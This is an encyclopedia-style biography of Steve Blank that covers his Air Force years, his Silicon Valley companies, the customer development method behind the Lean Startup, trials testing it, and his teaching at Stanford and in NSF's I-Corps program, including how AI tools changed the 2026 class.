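# Steve Blank: from Silicon Valley founder to Stanford teacher of defense innovation

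## Air Force service and eight technology companies, 1972 to 1999

Steve Blank (born 1953) is an American entrepreneur and teacher. His customer development method, which tests a new company's guesses on customers, became the basis of the Lean Startup movement. He built a class on the method at Stanford University, and the US National Science Foundation trains scientists with a version of that class. Since 2016 he has also taught Stanford students to apply the method to military problems.

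Blank wrote the method down only after he retired in 1999, following four years in the Air Force and 21 years in Silicon Valley companies. Most of the record of that time comes from Blank himself. By far the fullest source is the transcripts of three long interviews he gave in 2019 to Marguerite Gong Hancock of the Computer History Museum in California. He is a practised storyteller recalling conversations from 20 to 45 years earlier, and some of his dates conflict. He remembers enjoying the riots at the 1972 Republican convention in Miami, which opened on August 21, but also says he was in basic training in Texas from August 8. He is the only source for the revenues, market shares and remarks he recalls from these years.

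### The Air Force

Blank grew up in Queens, New York, the son of immigrants who divorced when he was five or six. He won a scholarship to Michigan State University, though he says he had meant to apply to the University of Michigan. He dropped out at about 18 and hitchhiked to Miami, where he found work at the airport fitting cargo planes with stalls for racehorses. He was more interested in the cockpit instruments than in flying, and someone told him that without college, the only place to learn to repair them was the Air Force. He enlisted in August 1972, as he recounts in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Steve Blank, part 1 of 3* (2019).

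Kinni (2016) wrote in a magazine profile that Blank left the University of Michigan before he enlisted. The interview is the better source on this point because Blank gives a detailed account of both universities in it and places the University of Michigan after the Air Force.

After basic training, Blank spent about nine months at Keesler Air Force Base in Mississippi learning electronics. He had asked for computers but was assigned electronic warfare, a term he had never heard. A ground missile battery follows an aircraft by bouncing radio pulses off it. Receivers on the aircraft pick up those pulses and warn the crew that radar has detected them. Jammers then transmit on the radar's frequency, so its operator sees noise or a false position. Blank repaired this kind of equipment, and planes could not take off unless it worked.

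Blank volunteered for Thailand and spent a year and a half at three bases there. At Korat, the first, he carried boxes out to the flight line, and after his shift he helped in the 160-person repair shop. After a week the sergeant in charge gave him a pile of broken equipment to see what he could do. He fixed it in a couple of hours and never went back to the flight line. By the end he had 15 people working for him, he told the Computer History Museum.

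Blank calls his posting probably the easiest part of the Vietnam War, and the dates support this. He enlisted in August 1972 and trained for nine months, so he arrived in about the spring of 1973, only months before American bombing in the region stopped that August. He did see one loss, when crew chiefs gathered around an empty parking bay because its plane had not come back. Decades later he came to understand that it was the last plane shot down over Southeast Asia. He has said that the war gave him a different idea of risk from that of his friends in California, because nobody died when a startup failed.

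His last posting was a B-52 bomber base in northern Michigan. He then enrolled at the University of Michigan to study electrical engineering and took a campus job building the emergency shutdown electronics for the university's research reactor. A professor told him he was a technician, not a designer. He left within a year and never earned a degree.

Interactive Systems, a 40-person company in Ann Arbor, hired Blank to install cable networks in factories and sent him to a Ford plant near San Jose in February 1978. Ann Arbor's newspaper carried one or two openings a week for electronics technicians, but Blank remembers 45 pages of them in San Jose's Sunday paper. He started answering the advertisements the next afternoon.

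### Joined and founded

The usual count of eight companies leaves out Interactive Systems, which Blank decided in hindsight was his first startup, and Pixar, where he consulted three days a week in the late 1980s. The biography Stanford University publishes with its course listings gives the same eight companies and 21 years. The Computer History Museum's *Steve Blank*, a short biographical page, gives "nearly 30 years", which cannot be right for a Silicon Valley career that ran from 1978 to 1999.

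Biographies also differ on how many companies he founded. Some say four, but the interviews support three: Ardent, Rocket Science Games and E.piphany. He joined the other five.

| Company | Dates | Blank's part | Product | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESL | From 1978 | Joined; instructor, then also test engineer | Intelligence-gathering systems for the US government | Continued as a defense contractor |
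| Zilog | Around 1980 | Joined; ran training, then junior product marketer | Microprocessors | Lost ground to Intel |
| Convergent Technologies | From 1981 to 1983 (he is unsure) | Joined; head of product marketing | Desktop workstations for other computer makers to sell | Went public; about $400 million in revenue within five years |
| MIPS Computers | 1984 to 1985 | Joined; ran marketing and sales, formal status disputed | Microprocessors | Went public; Silicon Graphics later bought it |
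| Ardent | From 1985 | Co-founder; vice president of marketing | Supercomputer with built-in graphics | Failed; investors merged it with a rival |
| SuperMac | From about 1988 | Joined; vice president of marketing | Graphics boards for the Macintosh | Went public |
| Rocket Science Games | Early to mid-1990s | Co-founder and chief executive | Video games | Ran out of cash; assets went to Sega |
| E.piphany | 1996 to 1999 | Co-founder; head of sales and marketing | Software for corporate marketing departments | Went public; later sold for a small part of its peak value |

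### ESL, Zilog, Convergent and MIPS

ESL did classified work in Silicon Valley. William Perry, a mathematician who later became secretary of defense, had founded it to apply computers to military intelligence. In the Cold War that meant collecting Soviet radio signals, including the telemetry that missiles send back in flight, and using them to work out what Soviet weapons could do and what the Soviet government intended.

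Much of the difficulty was pulling faint signals out of noise. ESL's digital filters computed each output value as a weighted sum of the last 128 or 256 samples of the signal. In 1978 this took racks of hardware, though a phone chip does it today. A complete system ran for about eight hours before something failed.

Blank had accepted a job at ESL as a laboratory technician at $40,000 a year, nearly three times his pay in Michigan. By the time he arrived, ESL had fired the man who hired him, and the job did not exist. He talked his way into a job as an instructor. ESL had six weeks to prepare a ten-week course for the Army on a system of three vans and six aircraft that intercepted radio traffic and located the transmitters.

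The company then posted him to South Korea and to a secret site in Australia. In Australia he read manuals he had no clearance for, kept in unlocked safes, and filled a notebook with what they implied about American intelligence collection worldwide. A security officer caught him after finding three long curly hairs in one of them. ESL later paid him to write a briefing for newcomers on the same subject. Outside records of these events are unlikely to surface because of the classification. The experience stayed with him, and decades later he built a lecture on the Valley's military origins.

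He left because without a degree he expected to rise no higher than junior program manager. Zilog, a chip company started by the former Intel engineer Federico Faggin, hired him to teach customers how to design with its microprocessors, and he later moved into marketing. Around the time he arrived, the company launched the Z8000, a 16-bit chip that could not run programs written for its successful Z80. Customers who had to rewrite their software anyway could choose Intel, whose newer chips let them reuse old code.

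Convergent gave Blank two examples of listening to customers, one good and one bad. Before he joined, its co-founder Allen Michels had tried to sell bare computer boards to manufacturers. Each ordered three or five and asked whether he also had an enclosure, an operating system and a word processor. Michels eventually said yes to everything, then recruited Ben Wegbreit and a team of programmers from Xerox's research center to build what he had claimed to have. Later, when Microsoft's DOS appeared, Blank wrote a memo urging Convergent to offer it alongside its own operating system, but Michels made him collect and destroy every copy.

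MIPS's venture investors brought Blank in to find customers for a processor based on Stanford research. The engineers needed to know in which order the chip should store the bytes of a number, since the big computer makers used different orders. Blank asked around, added up the requests and reported that the chip should support both, so the designers built in a switch. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Steve Blank, part 2 of 3* (2019), he describes this as a mistake, because a marketer in a young company should find the smallest set of features that will do, and he had brought back the largest. He quit after a year, when a new chief executive planned to hire someone above him, and then learned that the company regarded him as a consultant. He never went back to check his contract, so it is unclear whether MIPS ever employed him.

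### Ardent, SuperMac and Rocket Science

Blank reunited with Michels and Wegbreit at Ardent in 1985. Its ten or fifteen founders started without a product and settled on a supercomputer with graphics. At an early planning meeting, Blank offered an opinion on the graphics hardware. Michels shouted in front of the room that Blank knew nothing about it and should get out of the building until he had learned what customers needed. Blank spent three months asking them, and he dates the Lean Startup to that meeting.

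The research did not save Ardent. By the time Blank reported what people would buy, Michels had already sold a different plan to an investor, the Japanese company Kubota, and he threatened to fire Blank for repeating the findings. The machine also had a technical flaw that customers would have noticed. Its speed came from a vector unit, which performs one operation on many numbers at once, but such work makes up only part of most programs. By Amdahl's law, if a share *p* of a program's running time can use the fast unit, the whole program can run at most 1/(1 − *p*) times faster. At 80 percent, the limit is a factor of five, however fast the unit is. Blank drew a lesson about authority from the contrast with Convergent, where Michels, as founder, had met the customers himself and could change the plan. At Ardent, Michels sent others out and stayed inside with the investors.

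SuperMac had just come out of bankruptcy when Blank took over its marketing. He asked the department's 14 people who the customers were and got, as he tells it, probably 15 different answers. Thousands of registration cards sat unread in shoeboxes. Over two and a half weeks, he phoned 350 of the people who had sent them in. Most were graphics professionals who used the same four or so programs, read the same three magazines and would pay almost anything for speed. He rebuilt the department around these customers. In one interview, Blank says SuperMac's market share rose from 11 to 68 percent in two and a half years, though elsewhere in that interview he puts the starting share at about six percent.

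Blank learned from telephone interviews that speed and three magazines mattered, and his use of that knowledge was partly deceptive. He invented an independent-sounding "Potrero Benchmark Group", named after SuperMac's street, to get the magazines to adopt speed tests that the company's own engineers had written. SuperMac then won 14 reviews in a row. When engineering could deliver only one of ten planned boards, he had them slow it down by various amounts and sold the results as a product family. It is therefore hard to say how much the interviews contributed to SuperMac's success.

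Blank first became a chief executive at Rocket Science Games, where he stopped doing what had worked before. He and Peter Barrett, a young engineer from SuperMac, raised $4 million within a week to combine Hollywood video with computer games. Their customers turned out to be 14-year-old boys who wanted violent games. Blank disliked them and left it to his staff to talk to them. When an executive hired from Sega warned him in writing that the games were bad, he pointed to the company's press coverage.

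When Blank visited Tokyo, the head of Sega showed him a hall full of programmers and explained that Sega made about 150 games a year, of which five would be hits. Rocket Science was making two, so at Sega's rate its chance of having at least one hit was under 7 percent. Sega invested $5 million anyway. Blank blamed his partner at first and took years to accept that the failure was his. In *About Steve*, the biography on his website, he counts two large failures (Ardent and Rocket Science), one major success and several smaller ones.

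### E.piphany

Blank's big success came from Wegbreit's idea of automating corporate marketing. By 1996 software had automated customer support and was starting to automate sales, but nobody had done the same for marketing. Blank called it the stupidest idea he had ever heard, then changed his mind days or weeks later. Greg Walsh, an engineer from Convergent, joined as a founder, as did John McCaskey, who had already built much the same software for internal use at Silicon Graphics. Silicon Graphics let McCaskey take the software for free.

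They pitched 23 venture capital firms. About half objected to Wegbreit, who wanted to be chief executive, and they could raise money only after Blank persuaded Wegbreit to promise that they would hire a professional manager later. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Steve Blank, part 3 of 3* (2019), Blank says a new fund, Infinity Capital, then invested $4 million based on nine slides. The product shipped about nine months later.

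Blank's best example of how he now worked is the sale to the brokerage Charles Schwab. Mary Kelly, who ran database marketing there, was one of E.piphany's advisers. Blank told her he wanted her to buy a million dollars' worth of software, and asked her to teach him how to build a system she would think worth that price. She kept saying no, and at about the fifth meeting she explained that the product could not do "householding". If a husband and wife with different surnames both have accounts, a marketer wants to send one offer to their address, not two. That requires the database to recognize households as well as individuals, which E.piphany's was not designed to do. Salesmanship could not fix this, and Kelly pointed out that other customers would want householding too.

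Blank took Wegbreit, who ran engineering, to hear the request from Kelly instead of relaying it to the engineers himself. Wegbreit asked four or five questions, then said nothing about it for most of the drive home. When Blank pressed him, Wegbreit told him to show Schwab page six of the specification. Blank objected that it had only five pages. "Not anymore," Wegbreit said. Schwab bought once E.piphany could demonstrate the feature, and Schwab's name appeared beside Microsoft's in the share offering.

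This was a friendly test of the product, because E.piphany rewarded its advisers with stock. Blank insists that the stock was not meant to buy orders, and he does not say what Kelly received.

Blank also tells of a failed sales pitch from this time with Jay Larson, an accomplished Oracle salesman whom E.piphany had hired as vice president of sales. A customer's head of information technology threw them out. In the car park, Larson wanted to drive to the next appointment, but Blank wanted to stop and rewrite the presentation, since it had obviously failed. Larson protested that he had memorized it. At Oracle he had sold known products to known buyers, while E.piphany did not yet know who its buyers were or what would persuade them. Blank concluded that the company had hired Larson about 18 months too early, and he traces his later distinction between search and execution to that conversation.

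Larson was right about the price, though. McCaskey had thought the software might sell for $5,000, and Blank had thought $50,000. Larson told them that Oracle sold nothing for less than $500,000, and the price later reached $5 million for what Blank describes as the same product.

Blank put revenue at $3 million in the first year, $15 million in the second and $125 million in the third. Elsewhere in the interview he rounds this to "a hundred million" in three years. The third year probably extended past his departure, given when the product shipped, and it fell at the height of the internet boom, so its revenue is weaker evidence of his methods than that of the first two years.

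By then the venture firm Kleiner Perkins had invested and helped recruit Roger Siboni, the chief operating officer of the accounting firm KPMG, as chief executive. Siboni asked for a stake equal to a founder's and a salary of $250,000. The founders earned $60,000, and when Blank suggested doubling that, their Kleiner board member asked him who he thought he was.

Siboni then wanted Wegbreit out. Blank and Wegbreit had foreseen this and protected their stock in the company's state incorporation papers, so Wegbreit left with all his stock. Blank refused to tour to sell the shares to investors and resigned as well. He retired in September 1999, aged 45, the day before the company went public and a securities rule on trading by company insiders took effect.

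According to Blank, E.piphany's market value passed $8 billion by February 2000, before the bubble burst. He thinks Siboni was very good at running a business that already worked but had no instinct for finding a new one when the old customers disappeared. A few years later the company sold for $300 or $400 million, about a twentieth of its peak value or less.

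## Customer development and the Lean Startup, 1999 to 2013

People expected Blank to start a ninth company, and for a while he half expected to. He privately judged whether he was still fit to start one by whether he would still do what he had done at E.piphany. There he would phone someone in New York, say he would be across the street the next day, and ask for ten minutes over coffee. If they agreed, he took the overnight flight. After 1999 he knew he would no longer do this, and that a company he ran would lose to one run by someone who would. His one attempt, an electric car venture with JB Straubel, a young engineer who later co-founded Tesla, lasted about six weeks. Blank told Straubel it would take ten years and $50 million.

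Blank began a memoir instead, and summed up each company with a list of lessons. About 80 pages in, he saw on a skiing trip that the lessons fitted a larger pattern, he told the Computer History Museum. He dropped the memoir and spent two or three years turning the pattern into a theory.

The theory starts from the claim that a startup is not a small version of a large company. An established company already knows how to create something of value, get it to customers and earn money from it, and its job is to execute this business model. A startup has only guesses about these things and has to search for a model that works. Blank later defined a startup as "a temporary organization designed to search for a repeatable and scalable business model". Repeatable means that the next sale works like the last one, and scalable means that spending more on sales brings in more than it costs.

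### What startups did before

In the 1990s founders copied the routines of large companies. They wrote a business plan with a five-year forecast, raised money on it and hired heads of sales and marketing. Engineers wrote a full specification and then spent a year or more building everything in it, often in secret. Customers first saw the product shortly before the launch.

These steps suit a company that already knows its customers. In *Why the Lean Start-Up Changes Everything* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2013), Blank argues that a startup's plan is mostly fiction, and that the founders find this out only when the sales force tries to sell, after they have spent the money. One of his examples was Webvan, an online grocer that ordered about $1 billion worth of automated warehouses before it knew whether enough people would buy groceries that way. It went bankrupt in 2001.

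Blank says he read everything then in print about innovation and found almost nothing on new companies. He remembers *Crossing the Chasm*, Geoffrey Moore's book on selling new technology to its first customers and then to the mainstream, as not yet published. It came out in 1991, so more had been written on the subject than Blank recalls.

### The four steps

Blank published the theory in 2003 as *The Four Steps to the Epiphany*. He called the method customer development because he meant it to run alongside product development and get equal attention.

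The first step is customer discovery. The founders get their colleagues and investors to accept that the plan will change, then write down their guesses about the product, the customers, the price, the sales channel, how they will create demand and the kind of market they are entering. They take these guesses to possible customers and ask about the problem before showing any solution, then later show a rough product and watch the reaction. They want to learn whether anyone needs what they already intend to build, not to collect requests for features, as Blank mistakenly did at MIPS. The founders do this themselves, since only they can change the plan on the spot. Discovery ends when they can describe a customer with a problem worth paying to solve, and a product that such customers agree would solve it. If they can't, they revise their guesses and talk to customers again.

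In customer validation, the team tries to sell the product. People are polite in interviews, so Blank wants early orders or real use as proof. The best first buyers know they have the problem, have already tried a makeshift solution and have a budget. From these sales the team learns who decides, who pays and how long a sale takes. Validation ends when the team can repeat the sale at a price that covers its costs. If it cannot, it changes at least one guess and returns to discovery. A substantial change, such as a different customer or product, is called a pivot.

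Execution begins with customer creation, when the company first spends heavily on marketing and sales. In the last step, company building, the company replaces its small search team with ordinary departments, and managers who are good at running a known business take over much of the work.

The return path in this scheme runs from validation back to discovery, but Blank's own career suggests that a company may also have to go back from a later step. E.piphany had reached the last step when it lost its customers in the dot-com crash, and he says it then needed to search all over again.

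### Market types

The right way for a company to create demand depends on what Blank calls its market type. The company can enter an existing market, create a new one, or split off part of an existing market, either with a cheaper product or with one made for a neglected group.

Handheld organizers show the difference. When Palm launched its organizer in 1996, few people knew what one was for, so Palm had to teach them. In 1998 some of Palm's founders left to start Handspring, which released its first organizer in 1999. Buyers could compare it with Palm's, so Handspring could advertise a better product to people who already wanted an organizer.

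Market type affects a startup's revenue forecast as well as its advertising, and a founder who misjudges it can run out of money even after doing everything else competently. In an existing market, a better product can take sales from rivals in its first year, and a large launch may pay for itself. A new market has no rivals to take sales from, revenue may stay near zero for years, and a large launch wastes cash the company needs to survive. A company entering with a lower price has to find out how much quality buyers will give up for it, while one serving a niche has to find out whether the neglected group is big enough to support it.

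### An invented example

Suppose two founders plan a sensor that warns restaurants when a refrigerator is getting warm. They guess that owners lose $3,000 of food a year this way and would pay $40 a month for the sensor. They interview 30 owners. Only four have lost a refrigerator's contents in the past year, and the typical loss was $500. The sensor would cost $480 a year, nearly as much as the typical loss, and most owners have no such loss in a given year.

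One owner mentions a sister whose clinic had to throw away its vaccines. The founders interview 25 clinics and learn that 15 have lost stock in the past two years, at about $6,000 each time. They also learn, without having thought to ask, that in 18 of the clinics a nurse writes down the refrigerator's temperature by hand twice a day because the clinic has to keep a record.

The founders now build a minimum viable product, the simplest version that can test a guess. They put a shop-bought sensor in each of eight clinics, and every morning one founder types the readings into a spreadsheet and emails it to them. After a month, six clinics ask to keep the service. The founders finish discovery with a different customer and a partly different problem than they started with.

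For validation, they charge $100 a month and advertise online. They spend $6,000 on ads and sign up three clinics, or $2,000 per customer. Serving a clinic costs $40 a month, so a clinic that stays for two years brings in 24 × ($100 − $40) = $1,440 after service costs. They would lose $560 on each clinic, so growing faster would increase their losses.

So the founders return to discovery to test the sales channel. Clinics say they buy equipment from a medical distributor. The distributor wants 30 percent of the price, which leaves $30 a month after costs, or $720 over two years. Training its salespeople and installing the sensor costs $200 per clinic, so each sale now earns $520. Once the distributor's staff have sold the sensor to 20 clinics without the founders present, the founders have good reason to start spending. They have reached what the investor Marc Andreessen called product/market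 fit, where a product meets a need that enough customers will pay for. They are still guessing that clinics will stay for two years, though, and can't confirm it until then.

### Ries, Osterwalder and Dorf

*The Four Steps* covered customers but left product development mostly unchanged. Most software companies then used the waterfall method, in which engineers finish the specification before building and finish building before testing. Customers could influence such a product only at the start, because changing the specification later was slow and expensive.

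Eric Ries, a young programmer, supplied the missing part. In 2004 Blank invested in IMVU, which Ries had started with Will Harvey, Blank's former head of engineering, on the condition that both founders take his course at Berkeley. Harvey later admitted to muttering on the drive up that it was a waste of time, while Ries said it was a great idea.

IMVU made animated characters for online chat. As Ries tells it in *The Lean Startup* (2011), he spent six months making the product work with existing instant messaging services because he expected people to want to use it with their friends there. The people who tried it refused to invite friends before they had judged it for themselves, and they wanted a separate network where they could meet strangers. Ries threw away most of the code. He concluded that he could have learned this far sooner by offering the product before building it.

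Ries saw that customer development needed agile engineering, in which programmers build in short cycles and revise the product after each one. This lets a team use a customer's comments from one week to change the product the next. He named the combination the Lean Startup, after the "lean manufacturing" of Toyota's factories, and became its chief popularizer. Blank gives him full credit for this and calls him the Johnny Appleseed of the movement.

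Alexander Osterwalder supplied the third part, the Business Model Canvas, which he and Yves Pigneur presented in *Business Model Generation* (2010). The canvas is a single page with nine boxes for what the company offers, its customer groups, how it reaches them, how it keeps them, its income, its costs, and the resources, activities and partners it needs. A team writes a guess in each box and crosses it out when interviews prove it wrong. The canvas covers more than Blank's original list, which concentrated on the product and the market and had little on costs or partners. But it has no box for competitors or market type, so a team that uses it alone can overlook market type, which Blank thought decisive.

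Blank and Bob Dorf, an entrepreneur and consultant, wrote *The Startup Owner's Manual* (2012). It brought the canvas and agile engineering into the four steps and turned the steps into detailed instructions, with separate versions for physical products and for web and mobile products. The shorter *Startup Owner's Manual Strategy Guide* has a chapter on what it calls the toughest question, whether to pivot or proceed at the end of validation.

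Blank presented the method to managers of large companies in a May 2013 *Harvard Business Review* article. He titled his blog post about it *When Hell Froze Over*. In the article, he cited General Electric and the software company Intuit as early adopters and argued that customer feedback is worth more than secrecy in most industries.

Blank's main example is Blue River Technology, which two of his Stanford students started to build robotic lawn mowers. They talked to more than 100 customers in ten weeks. Golf courses were not interested, but farmers badly wanted a way to kill weeds without chemicals. The students built a prototype weeder in another ten weeks and raised over $3 million within nine months. The example illustrates a pivot well, but Blank chose it from hundreds of startups he had seen, so it is weak evidence of how often the method works.

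Blank called it "too grandiose" to claim that the method makes any one startup successful, and predicted only that a portfolio of startups using it would have fewer failures. He cited research by Shikhar Ghosh of Harvard that 75 percent of startups fail as the problem to be solved. Ghosh had studied venture-backed companies and counted any that did not return their investors' money as failures, a much broader definition than going out of business.

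### Whether the method works

The best evidence comes from researchers in Italy and Britain led by Arnaldo Camuffo and Alfonso Gambardella. In the first trial, reported in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020), they randomly divided 116 Italian startups into two groups and gave both ten sessions of training on getting feedback from the market. One group also learned to form a theory, derive hypotheses from it and test them, as scientists do. Over about a year, the founders in that group made radical pivots more often, which the researchers defined as major changes in what the firm offers or to whom.

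A sample of 116 is small, but Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues added three more trials, in Milan, Turin and London, in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (2024), bringing the total to 759 firms. Each instructor taught both kinds of class. Research assistants then phoned the founders about every four weeks, for up to 16 months in Italy and nine in London.

One founder in London shows what the extra training involved. He sold consumer electronics, and he theorized that customers know little about technology and only want their particular problem solved. If so, they should respond better to solutions than to products. He tested this by advertising some memory cards as the right card for a specific device, and the rest in the usual way. The cards advertised for a specific device sold much better, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

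| Outcome | Effect of the extra training, all 759 firms | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up the project | 9.8 percentage points more likely | 0.001 |
| Number of radical pivots | 0.05 fewer | 0.486 |
| Pivoted exactly once | 8.3 points more likely | 0.003 |
| Pivoted more than twice | 3.7 points less likely | 0.001 |
| Revenue over the period | €6,999 more | 0.030 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the training had no effect. The results on giving up and on pivoting more than twice are the strongest by that measure. About a third of the firms gave up during the study, and those with the extra training did so more often and about 2.7 weeks sooner. The estimate was in the same direction in all four trials, though in the original trial it was small and could easily have been due to chance.

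The first trial found an increase in the number of pivots, but none of the three later trials did. In the combined sample, more founders pivoted once and fewer pivoted repeatedly. Camuffo and colleagues think that a founder with a theory wastes fewer attempts, which is plausible, but they arrived at this explanation after seeing the data.

The revenue result is fragile. Average revenue was only about €15,750, many firms earned nothing, and one earned almost €1.5 million. That one firm's revenue equals more than half of the total revenue gap between the two groups, so a few firms could have produced the effect. Turin was the only one of the four trials to show a clear gain on its own, about €3,250.

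These trials test only part of Blank's method. The comparison group also learned the canvas, customer interviews and surveys, and could use them as it liked. The trials therefore measure what a founder gains by stating hypotheses and testing them strictly, beyond having the tools. Blank asks for that discipline too, so the results support a central part of his method. They also suggest that teaching people the canvas and sending them out to talk to customers is not enough. But no group worked in the old way, by writing business plans or building in secret, and the trials did not test the four steps in order, the market types or agile engineering.

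The better-trained founders also gave up more often, which fits poorly with Blank's prediction of fewer failures. Camuffo and colleagues count this as a benefit, because dropping a bad idea early frees time and money for a better one. Nobody can observe what the abandoned projects would have earned, but the group that gave up more often did not earn less overall, so it probably was not abandoning its best ideas.

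Michael Leatherbee and Riitta Katila examined a version of the method closer to Blank's own in a 2020 study of 152 teams in I-Corps, the National Science Foundation program that uses his curriculum. As Blank expected, teams that formed hypotheses went on to test them on customers, and this testing helped them settle on a business idea. Team members with an MBA tended to resist the method. Because all the teams took the program, the study cannot establish whether it improved their results.

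### Does feedback favor small ideas?

Gambardella has also criticized the method. In a 2020 article in the journal *Long Range Planning*, Teppo Felin, Gambardella, Scott Stern and Todd Zenger argued that quick customer feedback steers founders toward small improvements. Customers can easily judge a slightly better version of something they know, but an original idea often looks wrong to them at first, so a founder who trusts early reactions may drop it. They also objected that every company using the canvas answers the same nine questions, when a founder most needs their own theory of what others have overlooked. Without such a theory, they argued, a founder cannot tell which customers to ask or which answers matter.

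Nancy Bocken and Yuliya Snihur replied in the same journal that experiments can also lead to new kinds of business, partly because they involve customers and partners early. Blank's books also partly answer the objection. Discovery starts from the founders' vision, not from a survey of what people want, and he warns that customers in new markets have nothing to compare the product with. But the objection is strongest on how founders form that vision, and he gives them little help with this.

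The trials support the critics in one respect, since founders who learned to start from a theory did somewhat better than founders who had the same tools without one. But they do not settle the argument, because the researchers did not measure how original the founders' ideas were, and a radical pivot can lead to an ordinary business. A direct test of the objection would compare the originality of the ideas that founders keep after talking to customers with that of the ideas they drop.

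## Teaching the method: Stanford, I-Corps and the arrival of AI, 2001 to 2026

Blank began teaching while he was still working out the theory. He gave guest lectures at the business school of the University of California, Berkeley, in 2001, and by 2004 he had his own class there, which IMVU's founders had to take. He later taught in Stanford's engineering school too. In The Stanford Review's *Service in Silicon Valley*, Blank recalls that when he started at Stanford, Jon Rubinstein, a former head of hardware at Apple, told him that he was a born entrepreneur and that nobody could teach entrepreneurship. Blank asked why, in that case, he was doing it.

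Accounts of Blank's time at Columbia University give different dates, probably because he taught its students in two settings. Before 2011 he was already teaching in an executive MBA program that Columbia ran jointly with Berkeley, and he later taught his own short class at Columbia's business school in New York.

Business schools then taught entrepreneurship largely through case studies. Students read about a decision a company had faced and argued over what its managers should have done. Blank objected that a case gives students the relevant facts, while founders have to find them themselves. Courses usually ended with a business plan, and a student could get a top grade for presenting guesses persuasively without finding out whether they were true.

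### Ten weeks at Stanford

In January 2011 Blank and two venture investors, Ann Miura-Ko and Jon Feiber, started the Lean LaunchPad class at Stanford. The format changed little over the next 15 years. The instructors interview applicants months ahead and in recent years have admitted eight teams of four or five students to each class. Until 2026, a team typically came to the first session with slides or a rough sketch of its product and its guesses written on the Business Model Canvas.

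Every week after that, each team interviewed 10 to 15 people, including regulators and anyone else who could help or block a sale. It then told the class what it had believed, done and found, and what it would do next. Students watched the lectures at home, so the instructors could spend class time criticizing the presentations, often bluntly.

The teams also built a series of prototypes. In *AI Killed the MVP* (2026), Blank explains that a minimum viable product could test any part of the business, not just the product. A price list could test whether customers would pay, and a list of parts could test the costs.

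The students think they are there to confirm their idea, but the instructors expect most of the students' guesses to be wrong, so they do not penalize teams for changing direction. In the last week, each team gives a "lessons learned" presentation about how its idea changed and why, and a team can do well even if it found no business worth starting.

The eight teams in the spring 2025 class interviewed 935 people, or about 117 per team, according to Blank's *Lean Launchpad at Stanford* (2025). Most students spent 15 to 20 hours a week on the class, about twice the usual load. Students report their own interview counts, and Blank admits that some pad them. The instructors compare cheating in an entrepreneurship class to "cheating in your parachute packing class", so they let all but the worst cases go.

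In 2024 all eight teams decided to start companies, which had never happened before. Lee Redden, a student in the first class, co-founded Blue River Technology, the weeding-robot company that John Deere later bought. He now helps teach the class.

### I-Corps

Blank blogged about the first class while teaching it. Errol Arkilic, who worked on commercialization at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, read the posts. He said Blank had developed "the scientific method for startups", with the canvas as the laboratory notebook, and asked him to adapt the course for scientists. NSF announced the Innovation Corps, or I-Corps, in July 2011, and the first 21 teams started that October.

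An I-Corps team has at least three members: an entrepreneurial lead, often a graduate student, who runs the project; a technical lead who knows the science; and a mentor from industry. Scientists were used to testing hypotheses, but not with customers.

Medicine needed its own version, because a company with a new drug has to get it through clinical trials, win regulators' approval and persuade insurers to pay for it. Blank taught one with the University of California, San Francisco, in 2013, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted it in 2014. The Department of Energy followed in fiscal 2016 with a program for its national laboratories. NSF (2023) counted 950 participants in the NIH program and more than 580 in the Department of Energy's. Blank reports that the NIH teams have raised $634 million and the Energy teams $151 million.

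The newest official counts for NSF's own national program come from a biennial report by NSF (2025) and are cumulative through September 2024.

| To the end of fiscal year | Teams trained | Teams linked to a startup | Money raised by those startups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,315 | 644 (49%) | $0.30 billion |
| 2020 | 1,908 | 1,036 (54%) | $0.76 billion |
| 2022 | 2,546 | 1,380 (54%) | $3.17 billion |
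| 2024 | 3,231 | 1,696 (52%) | $7.01 billion |

Shorter regional courses trained another 4,361 teams in fiscal 2023 and 2024, and 27 percent of those teams have links to startups. An NSF dashboard still in development lists 1,284 startups and $6 billion for the whole program, so the official figures don't agree. In September 2026 Blank gave relatively low figures of about 3,500 teams and more than 1,400 startups for all the agencies together.

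I-Corps was still running in 2026. NSF opened a new call for national teams in September 2025, and a mid-2026 NSF letter lists I-Corps among the initiatives of the directorate responsible for it. The program received $50.1 million in fiscal 2024, the latest year covered by the biennial report.

### What the counts leave out

These numbers don't show what the training caused. The researchers who apply usually think they already have something to sell, and NSF chooses among them, so some would have started companies anyway. The biennial report has no comparison group to show how many.

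NSF writes in its report that 1,696 teams "have launched startups", but the report's table lists them only as linked to one, and according to a footnote, some were already companies before they took the course. Since 2012, 333 teams have come through federal grant programs for small businesses. If all of these are among the 1,696, about a fifth of the teams with startups had them before the training.

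The funding figures are even harder to interpret. Total funding more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, while the number of teams grew by 27 percent. Venture capital made up 80 percent of the increase. A few very large investments could have produced that increase, but the report does not break down the funding by company.

Counting startups is also an odd way to judge this course, because every team that drops a bad idea lowers the success rate. A more informative study would compare participants with applicants who narrowly missed selection, looking at both their companies and the time they spent on ideas that failed.

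### The first day of class in 2026

When the spring 2026 class met, all eight teams demonstrated what looked like finished products, including one for sleep apnea in children and another for freight forwarding. Previous classes had needed weeks or months to get that far. In *AI and Teaching*, an April post, Blank described a "massive acceleration" of customer discovery and validation, though by the third week he had noticed that teams could build more products than they could test.

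By June he was much less enthusiastic. In *Lean Launch Pad 2026 @ Stanford* (2026), he writes that the students took a polished product as proof that customers wanted it, and so changed direction late. Earlier teams had typically pivoted three or four times.

His explanation is that the product got in the way of the interviews. People who see a finished product talk about it, often politely, instead of describing their own problem, so the teams collected compliments. The teams also let AI summarize the interviews and missed things they would have caught by struggling through the notes themselves. Changing the product had become easy, but the students were attached to it and the instructors had to push them to let it go. One team had the opposite problem and built a new product every week without letting its evidence accumulate.

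Customers had the same tools, and some were already building their own alternatives. Some who would once have shared data with students now asked for confidentiality agreements.

This account is plausible, but it rests on the instructors' impressions of eight teams. Blank gives no count of pivots for 2026 and no measure of how well the students understood their customers. He says the students used AI instead of customers for insight, yet the teams reported 978 interviews, more than in either of the two previous years. Unless the teams padded their interview totals much more than before, the problem was what they asked and heard rather than how many people they met.

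Blank had already written in 2025 that every team used AI to build working prototypes in hours. He repeated the sentence in his 2026 report, including the claim that this was the first year it had happened. The difference in 2026 was that teams had products before the class began. That fits his explanation, since a product built before the interviews can't reflect anything learned in them.

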